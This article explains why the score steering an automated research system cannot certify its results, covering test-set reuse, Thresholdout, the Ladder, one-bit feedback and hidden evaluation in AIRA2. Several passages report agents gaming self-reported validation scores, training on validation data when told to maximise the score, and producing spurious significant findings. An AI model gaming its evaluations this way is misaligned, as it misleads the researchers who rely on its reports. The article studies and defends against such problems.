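# Certifying automated scientific results with hidden tests, replication, physical assays and independent review

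## Why the score that guided a search cannot certify its result

An automated research system is software, usually built on a large language model, that proposes, runs and evaluates experiments with little human direction. Earlier scientific uses of AI mostly handled single tasks, such as predicting the structure of a protein. Newer systems search the literature, form hypotheses, write and run code, analyse the output and draft papers. The survey *AutoResearch AI* (2026) describes them as already strong in search, drafting and coding but much weaker at validating results and rejecting bad ones. This weakness matters more as experiments become easier to run, because a system that runs a thousand experiments and reports one can select a result that looks good only by chance.

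### The research loop

Most of these systems work in a loop. The system proposes a candidate, which may be a program, a hypothesis or a recipe for a material. It runs an experiment on it, scores the outcome and uses the score to choose the next attempt. When the budget runs out, it reports the candidate that scored best.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) formalize the search loop for machine learning in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. At step t, the system trains a model on one dataset, receives the model's score on a second (the validation set) and decides what to try at step t + 1. After T steps, it reports its best model, ĥ, and that model's error on the validation set, R̂(ĥ). A user of the model cares about R(ĥ), its average error over all the cases it could be given. The reported error is too low by R(ĥ) − R̂(ĥ).

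A search is adaptive when each new attempt depends on the results of earlier ones. The steering signal is the score or ranking used to choose what the system tries next. Certifying evidence is the evidence people use to decide whether a claim stands, and it has to stay out of the search that produced the claim. Adaptive reuse means using the same evidence repeatedly to choose later attempts, which makes that evidence overstate success. Leakage is any route by which information about the certifying evidence reaches the system before the final check, such as a test file in a readable folder or, less obviously, a test score that the system can request repeatedly.

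### The best of a thousand guesses

A search can overstate its result without cheating or faulty code. Suppose that a system generates 1,000 independent candidates for answering a yes-or-no question, and that all of them are worthless. Their answers bear no relation to the right ones, so each has a true accuracy of 50%. The system scores them all on the same 1,000 test items. Each score then behaves like the share of heads in 1,000 coin flips, with a standard error of

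√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0158,

or about 1.6 percentage points. Roughly two thirds of the candidates will score between 48.4% and 51.6%.

The system reports only the highest score. The largest of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard errors above the mean, so the best candidate should score about 50 + 3.24 × 1.58, or 55.1%. A reader who saw only this candidate would calculate that a random guesser scores this high only about six times in 10,000, and would reasonably conclude that the candidate had some skill. But the best of 1,000 random guessers is expected to score this high. On 1,000 new items, the candidate's expected accuracy is 50%, with a standard error of 1.6 points, because the extra five points came from chance matches between its answers and the old items.

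The size of the error depends on how many candidates the system tried. The best of 10 should score 52.4%, the best of 100 should score 54.0%, and the best of a million should score 57.7%. A larger test reduces the error. On 10,000 items, the best of 1,000 guessers should score only 51.6%. The number of attempts is therefore part of the result. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about published benchmarks, where success in one attempt and success in the best of several measure different things.

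Selection distorts statistical tests in the same way. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four coding agents (language models that can write and run code) simulated data in which every true effect was zero, and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a statistically significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, whereas an analysis fixed in advance would have produced one about 5% of the time. Even a mild preference for favourable results raises the false alarm rate. In one of the paper's examples, an agent chooses between two analyses and picks the first with probability 1 − p, where p is that analysis's p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme if there is no effect). When the agent picks the first analysis, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% gives a false alarm 9.75% of the time.

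Real candidates are rarely independent, and this usually makes the error smaller than in the worked example. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) compared choosing a model from an automated machine-learning search by its test score with choosing one by its score on separate validation data. Choosing on the test set inflated the result by 0.27 accuracy points at the largest budget, while the formula for independent candidates gave a bound of 1.30. All the candidates were scored on the same items, so much of the random error in their scores was shared and canceled out when they were compared. Small tests can still produce large errors. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), language models rewrote their own instructions and kept any rewrite that scored better. The final score exceeded accuracy on held-out items by 13 to 20 points with 16 reused test items, and by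 1 to 5 points with 256.

### What adaptive choice adds

The thousand guessers all existed before anyone scored them, but a research system receives each score before it makes the next candidate, so its later candidates carry information about the test items. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) identifies this loss of independence between the model and the test data as the reason the usual confidence bounds fail.

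A statistician can correct for the number of candidates in a fixed list, but that number is much harder to determine for an adaptive search. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes such a search as a tree. On a test of n items, a score can take n + 1 values, and each value may lead the system to a different next candidate. After k rounds the tree can hold about (n + 1)^k candidates, and a correction has to cover all of them, including those the system would have made only if the scores had been different. With 1,000 items, ten rounds already allow about 10^30 candidates. The coding agents that Gunsilius and colleagues studied sometimes corrected their own p-values for multiple testing, but the correction failed because the family of analyses it covered also depended on the data.

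A procedure from the same textbook shows how much a single adaptive step can add to a score. It discards those of the 1,000 random guessers that scored 50% or less, then submits one new candidate that answers each item by majority vote among the roughly 500 that remain. The remaining guessers beat 50% by an average of only 1.3 points on these items, but the vote combines their small advantages, and the new candidate should score about 71%. Its true accuracy is still 50%. A fixed list would need about 10^40 guessers for its best member to score as high.

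In general, the largest error over a fixed list of k candidates grows no faster than √(log k / n), but an adaptive sequence of candidates can produce an error that grows like √(k / n). *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) compares these rates and says that factors in ordinary practice evidently prevent the worst case. One is that successful models resemble one another. When researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two heavily reused image-recognition benchmarks, the models scored lower than before, but those that had done better on the old set generally did better on the new one.

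Research agents can also avoid overfitting the validation set they search against. Bertran and colleagues found that a fresh agent, given a description of at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), could largely match the performance that another agent had reached by searching against a validation set. A description that short could hardly carry the quirks of the validation items. When the researchers instead gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score by any means, that score was more than 10% better than the score on held-out data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

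A search can still overfit to a test when the data are hidden and only a score is returned. In an experiment in *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent searched for a way to choose 32 of 107 benchmark tasks so that a model's results on the 32 would predict its score on the full set. The agent worked with results from six models and received only a validation error for each method it tried. Over 34 methods, the error it saw fell from 2.43 to 0.01 percentage points, but the error on a seventh model, which the researchers had withheld, went from 3.90 to 4.00. This is an extreme case, because six models are very little evidence to search against, but the score that guides a search cannot by itself show whether the search has made a real improvement or only fitted the test.

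Fresh data from the same source corrects for luck, but it does not help if the score measures the wrong thing. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes "inversions", in which a candidate gets a higher average by damaging performance in some region that matters scientifically. The same bad candidate would also have the higher average on new cases, and only someone who looked at the regions separately would notice the damage.

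### The comparison with fuzz testing

In *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned*, a position paper from August 2026, He, Wang and colleagues propose separating the signal that guides a search from the check that judges its results, as software testers already do in fuzz testing. Fuzz testing looks for bugs by running a program on large numbers of varied inputs. A fuzzer takes an input from its stock, alters it, runs the program and records coverage, meaning which parts of the code the run reached. Inputs that reach new code go back into the stock to be altered again. Most runs reveal no bug, so the fuzzer uses coverage to guide its search. Reaching new code does not show that the program has a bug, so a separate check, the oracle, looks for evidence of one, such as a crash or a forbidden memory operation.

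He and colleagues argue that most automated research systems use one score both to steer the search and to certify its result. They cite the AI co-scientist, a system that generates hypotheses, as a case where these roles are separate. Language models debate competing hypotheses, and the outcomes feed an Elo rating, as used in chess, which determines which hypotheses the system develops further. Laboratory experiments, not the rating, are used to judge whether selected biomedical hypotheses are true. He and colleagues ask that every claimed discovery face evidence protected from the search: a hidden test, replication, a physical assay or independent review. In their design, the search may receive the verdict but never a score or marking scheme that it could optimise. Even verdicts reveal a little about the test if a system can request enough of them, which is why the mathematical guarantees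 for reused tests depend on limiting what each answer reveals.

The paper makes three predictions. A good steering signal should predict which candidates later pass protected validation. A search that uses this signal to choose its next experiment should yield more validated discoveries than repeated sampling does with the same resources. And protected validation should lower the false-discovery rate, the share of reported findings that are not true, compared with reporting whatever ranked highest on the steering signal. To test the third prediction, researchers would hold the candidates and the search record fixed and change only the rule for accepting a claim. He and colleagues have not run that comparison. Their one experiment, in simulated physics, concerns steering, and they call it an existence proof rather than an evaluation.

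Two studies suggest that a search result needs a check beyond the score that guided the search. In a simulation in *ProxyGuard* (2026), picking the candidate with the smallest p-value and validating it on the same data produced a false validation 43.46% of the time, compared with 3.08% with sealed data. *CONFIRM* (2026) tests a set of reporting rules for AI agents that analyse brain scans. When the rule requiring replication was removed, the rate at which the system endorsed claims without support in the literature rose by 26 percentage points. Neither result covers open-ended research, and support in the literature is an imperfect measure of truth.

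Lowering the false-discovery rate may also reduce true discoveries. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, asked agents to look for predictors of financial returns. Without a set standard of evidence, the agents claimed success in 16–44% of samples that contained no signal. Adding a one-sentence requirement of significance at the 5% level, after counting every specification tried, cut the rate to 0–3% for the three commercial agents. It also reduced their detection of a weak but real signal, from 74% to 45% for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 59% to 6% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The requirement changed the agents' standard of proof but gave them no new evidence, so this result does not test protected validation. It does suggest that any such test should count the discoveries lost as well as the errors avoided.

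In real fuzzing campaigns, testers rely on checks that are imperfect, delayed or dependent on human help, but they still keep those checks separate from coverage because the two measure different things. He and colleagues use this practice to answer the objection that research, unlike fuzzing, has no oracle. A crash is a fact about a program, the objection goes, whereas no procedure decides whether a scientific hypothesis is true. Their reply is sound up to a point, because a fallible check can still expose a result that scored well by luck if the search had no chance to adapt to the check. The check gives much less protection if it shares the faults of the score that guided the search, as when the same language model ranks the hypotheses and then judges the winner. Its errors therefore need to be independent of those that the search could exploit. He and colleagues also limit the analogy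 to search within a declared problem, so it does not cover a system that changes what counts as a discovery along the way.

### Four forms of certifying evidence

Research agents seldom set up such checks unprompted. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) found that coding agents rarely set data aside or fixed their criteria in advance, even when the data would have allowed it. The certifying evidence usually has to come from outside the system, and the suitable form depends on the claim.

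A hidden test scores a finished result on data or questions whose answers the system cannot see, to check whether the result holds on cases that the search never used. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) requires the system to commit to its final output before anyone reveals the sealed score. This score measures how well the output performs, but not whether the system's experiments were needed to reach it, since another agent might get there from the starting information alone.

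Replication means obtaining a result again with new data, a new implementation, new conditions or a new team. It tests whether the finding holds when the circumstances that produced it change. Reproduction means obtaining the reported result again from the same data and code, which shows only that the computation gives the reported number. Anyone who reran the winning guesser on its original 1,000 items would get 55% every time, so the false finding would reproduce perfectly. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that a replay of stored evidence checks a recorded computation and is not a new experiment. Rerunning the original code is still worthwhile. In that study, it revealed that one paper stated a parameter value that its released code did not use.

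A physical assay is a laboratory measurement of whether a substance, organism or material behaves as claimed. It tests whether a computer prediction holds in the physical world, which more computation on the same model cannot settle.

Independent reviewers are qualified people who did not help produce a claim and whose opinions did not guide the search behind it. They judge whether the evidence and reasoning support the claim, and they can notice when a score measured the wrong thing. They can easily lose their independence. If a system keeps revising a paper in response to their comments until they accept it, their opinions have guided the search, and new reviewers are needed to certify the paper.

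## Hidden tests that limit what each query reveals

The standard remedy for adaptive reuse is to test each new candidate on fresh data, but a project with 100 candidates would then have only a hundredth of its test data for each. Since 2015, computer scientists have worked on methods that need less data because all candidates share one test set. Researchers query this set only through a program that limits how much each answer reveals.

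### Thresholdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, introduced a program of this kind called Thresholdout. The analyst can examine the training data freely but can reach the holdout set, the data kept back for testing, only through Thresholdout. A query is any function that gives each data point a value between 0 and 1. To ask for the accuracy of a classifier, for example, the analyst submits a function that is 1 where the classifier is right and 0 where it is wrong. Before the first query, the operator sets a threshold T, a noise level and a budget B. Thresholdout then handles each query as follows:

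1. If the budget has run out, it refuses to answer.
2. It computes the average value of the query on the training set and on the holdout set.
3. It adds random noise to T and checks whether the two averages differ by more than this noisy threshold.
4. If they do not, it returns the training average.
5. If they do, it returns the holdout average with fresh noise added, and takes one unit from the budget.

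The analyst can already compute the training average, so when Thresholdout returns it, the analyst learns only that it is close to the holdout average. When the two averages are far apart, the query has probably overfitted the training data, and Thresholdout returns the holdout average with a little noise added.

The noise gives Thresholdout a property called differential privacy, which computer scientists first developed to protect individuals in databases. Replacing a single holdout item would change the probability of any given series of answers by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε = 2B/(σn), σ is the noise scale and n is the number of holdout items. When ε is small, the answers reveal almost nothing about any one item, so an analyst cannot use them to build a classifier that fits the quirks of those items. The property still holds after any further processing of the answers, so the guarantee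 needs no assumption about how the analyst, or an automated research system, chooses the next query.

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on simulated data. They generated 10,000 training points and 10,000 holdout points, each with 10,000 random attributes, and labeled every point +1 or −1 by coin flip, so no classifier could be expected to beat 50% accuracy on new data. Their simulated analyst followed a common strategy. It kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and a magnitude of at least one standard deviation (0.01) in each. It then took the 500 with the strongest training correlations and combined them in a simple vote.

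With an ordinary holdout, this classifier had an apparent accuracy of over 63% on both sets, 13 points above chance. The holdout result was false because the analyst had used the holdout set twice, once to select the attributes and once to score the classifier. A random correlation exceeds one standard deviation in a given direction with probability 0.159, so a worthless attribute passes the filter with probability 2 × 0.159² ≈ 0.05, and about 500 of the 10,000 get through. These have an average correlation of about 0.0153 with the holdout labels. Together they give a signal of 7.6 against noise of √500 ≈ 22.4, which is enough to classify about 63% of these particular points correctly.

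When the analyst had to select attributes through Thresholdout, with a threshold of T = 0.04, there was essentially no overfitting to the holdout set. Thresholdout's reported accuracy was off by up to 4 points, because it repeats a training figure whenever the error is within the threshold. In a second simulation, 20 of the attributes had a weak real signal, and the analyst still found a good classifier. The simulations used less noise than the proof requires, and a different type of noise, so they illustrate the method but don't confirm the theorem.

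### How many queries a holdout set can answer

The number of queries that a holdout set of n items can answer grows exponentially with n if the analyst fixes them all in advance, but only in proportion to n if the analyst chooses them adaptively and receives exact averages. Adding independent noise to every answer raises the adaptive limit to roughly n², as Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015). The Thresholdout algorithm can answer exponentially many adaptive queries, provided that the number of queries that overfit grows more slowly than n².

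Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm that must answer every query can accurately answer many more than n² adaptive queries from an adversarial analyst. Slower algorithms can, but their running time grows with the number of possible data points, which doubles with each yes-or-no attribute. Thresholdout avoids this limit because it has to reveal a holdout value only when a query overfits.

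The constants in the proof are large. Suppose a research group wants 1,000 answers, all correct to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, and sets a budget of 10 overfitted queries. The theorem requires a holdout set of about 69 million items. Testing each query on its own fresh data would take about 2,100 items, or 2.1 million in all. With this budget, the theorem guarantees a saving over fresh data only above roughly 30,000 queries. Dwork and colleagues say that the parameter values in the proof are not meant for direct use, but anyone who chooses more practical values gives up the formal guarantee.

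The budget is a second difficulty for automated research, because most ideas a system tries will fail, and each one that looks good on the training data but not on the holdout set uses up a unit. *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) addresses this with a test that returns only "true" or "false", without indicating how well a hypothesis fits. If the researcher tries at most s hypotheses and stops after k of them pass, the probability of accepting any false one is at most s^k × p, where p is the false-positive rate of a single test.

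For 1,000 hypotheses, one discovery and an overall error rate of 5%, each test needs a false-positive rate of 0.00005. The same correction would apply to 1,000 hypotheses fixed in advance, even though the researcher chose these adaptively. This is because every answer before the first discovery is "false", so the researcher could have written down the whole sequence beforehand by assuming that each hypothesis had failed and deciding what to try next. Allowing more discoveries requires a stricter rate, because each "true" can occur at many points in the sequence and change which hypotheses are tested next. With three discoveries, the required rate falls to 5 in 100 billion. The necessary holdout set still grows only in proportion to k log s, where k is the number of discoveries and s the number of hypotheses, since for many standard tests a tenfold stricter error rate needs only a fixed number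 of additional items.

A pass does not show how large an effect is, so Nakkiran and Błasiok recommend measuring it afterwards on a separate holdout set. Their method fits the proposal by He and colleagues that a search may receive a verdict but not a score, and it quantifies how much each verdict reveals about the hidden data.

### The Ladder

Machine-learning competitions face the same problem. On Kaggle, a platform that hosts them, teams submit predictions for test items whose labels they cannot see. A public leaderboard shows each team's score on part of the test set during the contest, and a private leaderboard ranks the teams on the rest at the end. Because teams can submit repeatedly, they can use the public scores to learn about the hidden labels.

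*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed a leaderboard that releases a new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of a fixed step η, only when a submission's error on the hidden labels is more than η below the team's best released score. Otherwise it shows the old score again, so a team sees the same response whether its submission was slightly better or much worse.

This works because the displayed error can fall only a limited number of times. Errors lie between 0 and 1, so with a step of 0.01 the displayed error can fall only about 100 times, however many submissions a team makes. A list of when those falls occurred and what the new errors were describes all the feedback the team received. The number of possible feedback histories therefore stays small, and so does the number of submissions that the feedback could have led to.

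For k submissions and n test items, the Ladder's worst error in the displayed best score is at most about (log(kn) / n)^(1/3), while an ordinary leaderboard can be wrong by about √(k / n). Because of the cube root, halving the Ladder's guaranteed error takes about eight times as many test items, instead of the usual four. Blum and Hardt also proved that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below about √(log k / n). This limit applies even when all the submissions are fixed in advance, so it comes from the chance that the best of many submissions scored well by luck, which limiting feedback cannot remove.

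The Ladder can support far more than n² submissions because, unlike Thresholdout, it guarantees only that the displayed score is close to that of the best submission so far, and gives no separate estimate for the others. For practical use, Blum and Hardt replaced the fixed step with a requirement that a new submission beat the previous best by at least one standard error of the difference between them. They call this a heuristic because the leaderboard applies the test repeatedly to submissions that may depend on the test data.

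The researchers tested this version against the majority-vote procedure that made random guesses look accurate. An attacker repeatedly submitted random labels for 12,000 items, of which 4,000 counted towards the public leaderboard. Under Kaggle's rule of reporting scores to five decimal places, the displayed error of the final vote fell well below its true value of 50%. Under the Ladder, the displayed error stayed within the range expected from the luckiest of that many random submissions, even after the researchers adapted the attack to it. Rounding scores more coarsely is a weaker defence, because in theory the attack still works when the leaderboard rounds to about 1.6 percentage points (1/√n for n = 4,000 items).

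Blum and Hardt also reran a real Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. The Ladder produced nearly the same rankings as Kaggle had, and the few changes among the top ten were not statistically significant. The contest had little overfitting, so the result shows that the Ladder does little harm when competitors behave normally, but not that it would have improved the ranking.

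The guarantee also assumes that each team has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed to keep the error within ε grows roughly as M / ε³, where M is the number of accounts a participant holds. An automated research system that runs many agents in parallel and lets them share feedback is in the same position as a participant with many accounts.

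### Less overfitting than the theory allows

In 2015, Dwork and colleagues cited Kaggle as clear evidence that reusing test sets causes overfitting, because public scores were often better than final ones. Larger studies in 2019 found weaker evidence of this. As Bertran and colleagues summarise this work, Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Models scored lower on them, but adaptive reuse did not seem to be the main cause, because improvements on the old sets largely carried over to the new ones.

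The worst-case theory had allowed much larger errors. It assumes an analyst who combines past scores as cleverly as possible to fit the test items, whereas ordinary competitors try to build better models. Blum and Hardt had already suggested one explanation, that analysts may in effect follow the Ladder's rule voluntarily by using the test score only to check whether their latest model clearly beats their best one. In 2019, Zrnic and Hardt found that other natural habits, such as giving more weight to recent results, also reduce overfitting. But the 2019 studies of benchmarks and contests concerned human researchers. An automated system can make many more attempts and may be instructed to maximise the score.

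### Counting what a research agent could have learned

Bertran and colleagues tested a further explanation in June 2026, this time with research agents. They proposed that a successful machine-learning strategy usually has a short description, which leaves little room for information about particular test items. Their analysis rests on a bound that holds for every description m in a set M at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

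|R̂(h_m) − R(h_m)| ≤ √(ln(2|M| / δ) / (2n))

The symbols have the following meanings:

- M is the set of all descriptions that could have reached the person or agent building the model. Researchers must fix this set before anyone looks at the validation data, and |M| is the number of descriptions in it.
- h_m is the model that results from description m.
- R̂(h_m) and R(h_m) are, as before, that model's validation error and its true average error.
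- n is the number of validation items.
- δ is the probability that the bound fails, for example 0.05.

For a single model chosen without the validation data, the probability that the two errors differ by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²), by Hoeffding's inequality. For |M| such models, the probability that any of them has so large a gap is at most 2|M|e^(−2nε²). Setting this expression equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound. The bound holds however adaptively an agent searches, because it covers every model that any possible description could have produced. Each additional bit of information doubles |M| and so adds ln 2 / (2n) to ε².

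In the first of their two tests, Bertran and colleagues restricted what the agent saw. Their one-bit version of the Ladder reports only whether the agent's latest model has a lower validation error than the best so far. It requires no minimum improvement and releases no score during the search.

The researchers allowed at most 50 queries and 7 improvements, and fixed both limits in advance. The first model always counts as an improvement, because there is nothing to compare it with. For the model at improvement j, the other j − 1 improvements could have occurred at any of the remaining 49 queries, so the number of possible feedback histories is "49 choose j − 1". The researchers divided the 5% failure probability equally among the seven possible improvements, which gives δ = 0.05 / 7 for each. With 5,000 validation items, the error at the first improvement is at most

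√(ln(2 × 1 × 7 / 0.05) / 10,000) ≈ 0.024,

or 2.4 percentage points. By the seventh, there are about 14 million possible histories and the bound is 4.7 points. The bound grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of histories:

| Improvement | Possible feedback histories | Largest error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 49 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 1,176 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 18,424 | 3.9 |
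| 5 | 211,876 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 1,906,884 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 13,983,816 | 4.7 |

Reporting exact scores would weaken the guarantee. An accuracy score on 5,000 items can take 5,001 values, so 50 scores can form 5,001^50 possible sequences. The same formula then gives an error of about 21 points.

The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus model and worked on eight datasets. The tasks were predicting income from census records, classifying synthetic gene-expression data, judging the sentiment of text, two kinds of image classification, generating images, modelling language and predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The agents could not open the validation files and had to submit each model to an evaluation program. Separate holdout data, which no agent could query, served as an independent check.

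On all eight datasets, the models of agents that received one-bit feedback performed as well on the holdout data as those of agents that received full scores, or slightly better. The differences between good and bad strategies were apparently large enough for a simple comparison to detect. This makes the one-bit ladder attractive in practice, because it provided a stronger guarantee without reducing the models' performance in these experiments.

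The guarantee applied to the five classification tasks, where each item's error is either 0 or 1. A sharper version of the bound reduced the margins to between about 0.6 and 2.5 points. Validation and holdout accuracy differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points, each within its task's margin. On CIFAR-10, the agent's last model classified about 94% of the 5,000 validation images correctly, and the interval for its true accuracy ran from roughly 91.4% to 95.9%. When the intervals for two checkpoints do not overlap, the later model is better with the stated confidence. With 5,000 images, this comparison could not certify an improvement from 93% to 94%, even if it were real.

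### Giving a fresh agent only a short description

In the second test, Bertran and colleagues gave the searching agent full scores but limited what it could pass on. Whenever it reached a new best score, another agent read its records and wrote a description of the winning strategy, which the researchers cut off at 32 or 64 tokens. A fresh agent then received the description and the training data, but no validation data and none of the original code. The descriptions were often dense shorthand for the model's architecture and training settings. The one for a CIFAR-10 model named a type of image network, its layer sizes and a few training parameters.

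With a 32-token description, the fresh agent matched the original at 38 of 41 checkpoints, failing at two ImageNet checkpoints and one CIFAR-10 checkpoint. Doubling the length to 64 tokens gave the same total. Fresh agents with no description only reached about the level of the original agent's first attempt, so the descriptions carried useful information. The researchers tried shorter descriptions on the language-modelling task. Performance held at 16 tokens and dropped sharply at 8, when the description lost details such as the batch size.

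Bertran and colleagues used a loose standard for a match, counting any result within 5% of the original's validation score in relative terms. A fresh agent could match an accuracy of 94% with a little over 89%. The test can therefore rule out a large advantage from overfitting, but not one of two or three percentage points, which would be enough to reorder many leaderboards.

The formal guarantee for this test is also weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, strings of up to 32 tokens and 5,000 validation items, the bound allows an error of about 20 points, nearly as large as the error for 50 exact scores. The bound is this loose because it counts every possible string, including gibberish, while real descriptions come from a much smaller set of sensible machine-learning choices. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the number of tokens as a practical measure of complexity.

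They then tested whether a failure to reproduce can reveal overfitting, using the runs in which agents had the validation data and were told to maximise the validation score. For some of these tasks they had also reduced the validation set or added wrong labels, and the agents trained directly on validation examples. Fresh agents given descriptions of up to 128 tokens failed to match the validation score at each of the 38 checkpoints where it was inflated by more than 10%. The fresh agents also failed at 6 of the other 64 checkpoints, a false-positive rate of about 9%.

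These results come from an extreme form of overfitting. An agent that trains on the validation data gains an advantage that can't be reproduced without that data, so a fresh agent was almost certain to fall short. An agent that overfits slightly, by choosing among hundreds of reasonable settings, would be harder to catch, because its final settings would fit in a short description and its score might be inflated by less than 5%. The six false alarms may also not be clear errors, since a checkpoint with a gap of 9% counted as not overfitted.

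The one-bit ladder gives a confidence interval for the models that the search produced, whereas the short description gives a guarantee only for the fresh agent's model. A close match between the fresh agent's model and the original is good evidence that the original strategy did not depend on particular validation items, but it does not provide a confidence interval for the original model. A researcher who needs the formal guarantee could report the fresh agent's model instead, but would need far more than 5,000 validation items for the bound to be useful.

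### Memorised test data

Both guarantees assume that information about the validation data can reach the model only through the restricted answers or the short description. However, a language model may already have been trained on that data. If an agent has memorized the correct labels, it can fit the validation set with its first submission, before the ladder has returned any feedback. The bound for one possible history would still be 2.4 points, but it would be invalid because the model was never independent of the validation items.

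The fresh agent doesn't protect against this, because it runs on the same language model and has the same memories. A description of a few tokens could be enough to make it use those memories. It would then match the inflated score, and the match would count in the test as evidence of a sound strategy.

Bertran and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that memory explains their results. The agents improved over many attempts instead of starting with their best model, and fresh agents did worse when the descriptions became too short. The researchers also barred agents from using pretrained image models on ImageNet, since those might have learned from the validation images. It is therefore unlikely that the agents recalled all the answers, but an agent that remembered only some of them could show the same pattern. The results on synthetic gene-expression data are a little more reassuring, because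 a language model is less likely to have memorised those data than a famous public benchmark, and fresh agents matched the original at all four of that task's checkpoints. Bertran and colleagues consider the problem unresolved and suggest repeating the tests on data collected after the language model's training ended.

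## Hidden data in machine-learning contests, materials prediction and simulated physics

Thresholdout and the Ladder limit what a search can learn from each query to hidden data. Most tests of research agents instead withhold the answers until the search is over. This is practical wherever someone already has the answers, as with past machine-learning contests, databases of known material properties and simulated worlds whose laws a programmer wrote.

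### Choosing an entry on MLE-bench

MLE-bench uses 75 past Kaggle contests to test agents that build machine-learning models. The agent receives a contest's training data and usually has 24 hours on one GPU to write a program that predicts the answers for a hidden test set. Its test score determines its rank among the human entrants on the original leaderboard, and a high enough rank earns a medal. The survey *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports that the first reference agent, AIDE running on OpenAI's o1-preview model, won medals in 16.9% of contests, and that two newer agents won medals in about 65% in half the usual time.

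An agent writes many programs during a run but can enter only one. Because it cannot see the test scores, it sets aside part of the training data for validation and enters the program with the best validation score. In 2025, Toledo and colleagues looked up the test scores of all the programs that the agents had written and found that entering the one with the best test score instead would have raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points.

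Part of this gap is luck that no agent could have foreseen, since the best test score among many programs is also partly due to chance. Choosing among the thousand random guessers by test score instead of validation score would appear to gain about five points, although none of them has any skill. The 9 to 13 points are therefore an upper limit on what an agent could have gained by choosing better among the same programs.

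*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) traces the rest of the gap to several faults. Agents reported their own validation scores and sometimes gamed them. They used the same validation data to guide the search and to choose the final entry. Bugs in the scoring code could inflate a score, and the software that read scores from an agent's output sometimes misread them. Agents also used different random splits of the data, so a mediocre program could win because its split was easy.

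### AIRA2's hidden evaluation

AIRA2 is a research agent that Meta researchers and their university colleagues introduced in March 2026. A central program keeps a population of candidate solutions and sends them to eight language-model agents, each with its own GPU. An agent usually modifies one candidate but combines two in 15% of cases. The central program scores the result, adds it to the population and assigns the next job. It chooses candidates for further work with probability proportional to (N − r + 1)^5, where r is the candidate's rank and N is the population size. In a population of 100, one of the top ten would be chosen about 47% of the time, so a falsely high score can misdirect much of the later search.

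Hambardzumyan and colleagues took the scoring away from the agents. Before each search, they split the contest's labelled data at random, and they used the same split for every candidate and every run:

| Data | Share of labelled data | What the agents receive | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 80% | Items and labels | Training models |
| Search set | 10% | Scores, but no labels | Guiding the search |
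| Selection set | 10% | Neither labels nor scores | Choosing the final entry |
| Contest test set | Separate | Neither labels nor scores | Scoring the final entry |

When an agent finishes a program, AIRA2 runs it in a separate container (an isolated software environment) and returns only its score on the search set. The agents can't read the labels or alter the scoring code. But they receive a score for every attempt, without the Ladder's restrictions, so they could still gradually overfit the search set. The selection set protects the choice of entry from any such overfitting, because its scores never reach the agents or guide the search.

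The researchers ran AIRA2 three times on each of 30 MLE-bench contests. Their main measure was percentile rank, which runs from 0 for last place to 100 for first. An entry in place R out of N scores 100 × (N − R) / (N − 1). They also ran a version in which the agents made their own validation splits and reported their own scores. Both versions used Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro.

| Search time | Percentile rank with hidden evaluation | Percentile rank with self-reported scores | Difference |
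|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 59.9 | 43.4 | 16.5 |
| 24 hours | 71.8 | 56.8 | 15.0 |
| 72 hours | 76.0 | 56.3 | 19.7 |

These differences come from the paper's results table. The paper's text, which refers to a graph, gives smaller gains of 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 points at 72 hours. Both sets of gains are large compared with the standard errors of the averages, about 4 points. The medal rate at 72 hours was 61.1% with hidden evaluation and 47.5% without it. AIRA2 achieved these results even though it kept a fifth of the labelled data out of training.

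### Was the earlier decline caused by overfitting?

Toledo and colleagues found that agents' test results got worse when the agents searched for longer, and attributed this to overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues argue that noisy, inconsistent scoring caused the decline. Their main evidence is that test results kept improving for 72 hours under hidden evaluation, even when the researchers chose the entry by its score on the search set, which the agents had been optimizing. Choosing by score on the selection set, which the search had not used, made only a marginal difference. If the agents had badly overfitted the search set, entries chosen on it should have done clearly worse on the test than entries chosen on the selection set.

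A common validation split would make comparisons between candidates less noisy. If each candidate's score has a standard error s, the difference between two scores has a standard error of √2 × s when the candidates use separate validation data and √(2(1 − ρ)) × s when they share it, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.9, sharing the data cuts the standard error of the difference by about two thirds. A search that lets every candidate use its own split loses this advantage, and the more candidates it tries, the more likely it is to find one with a lucky split.

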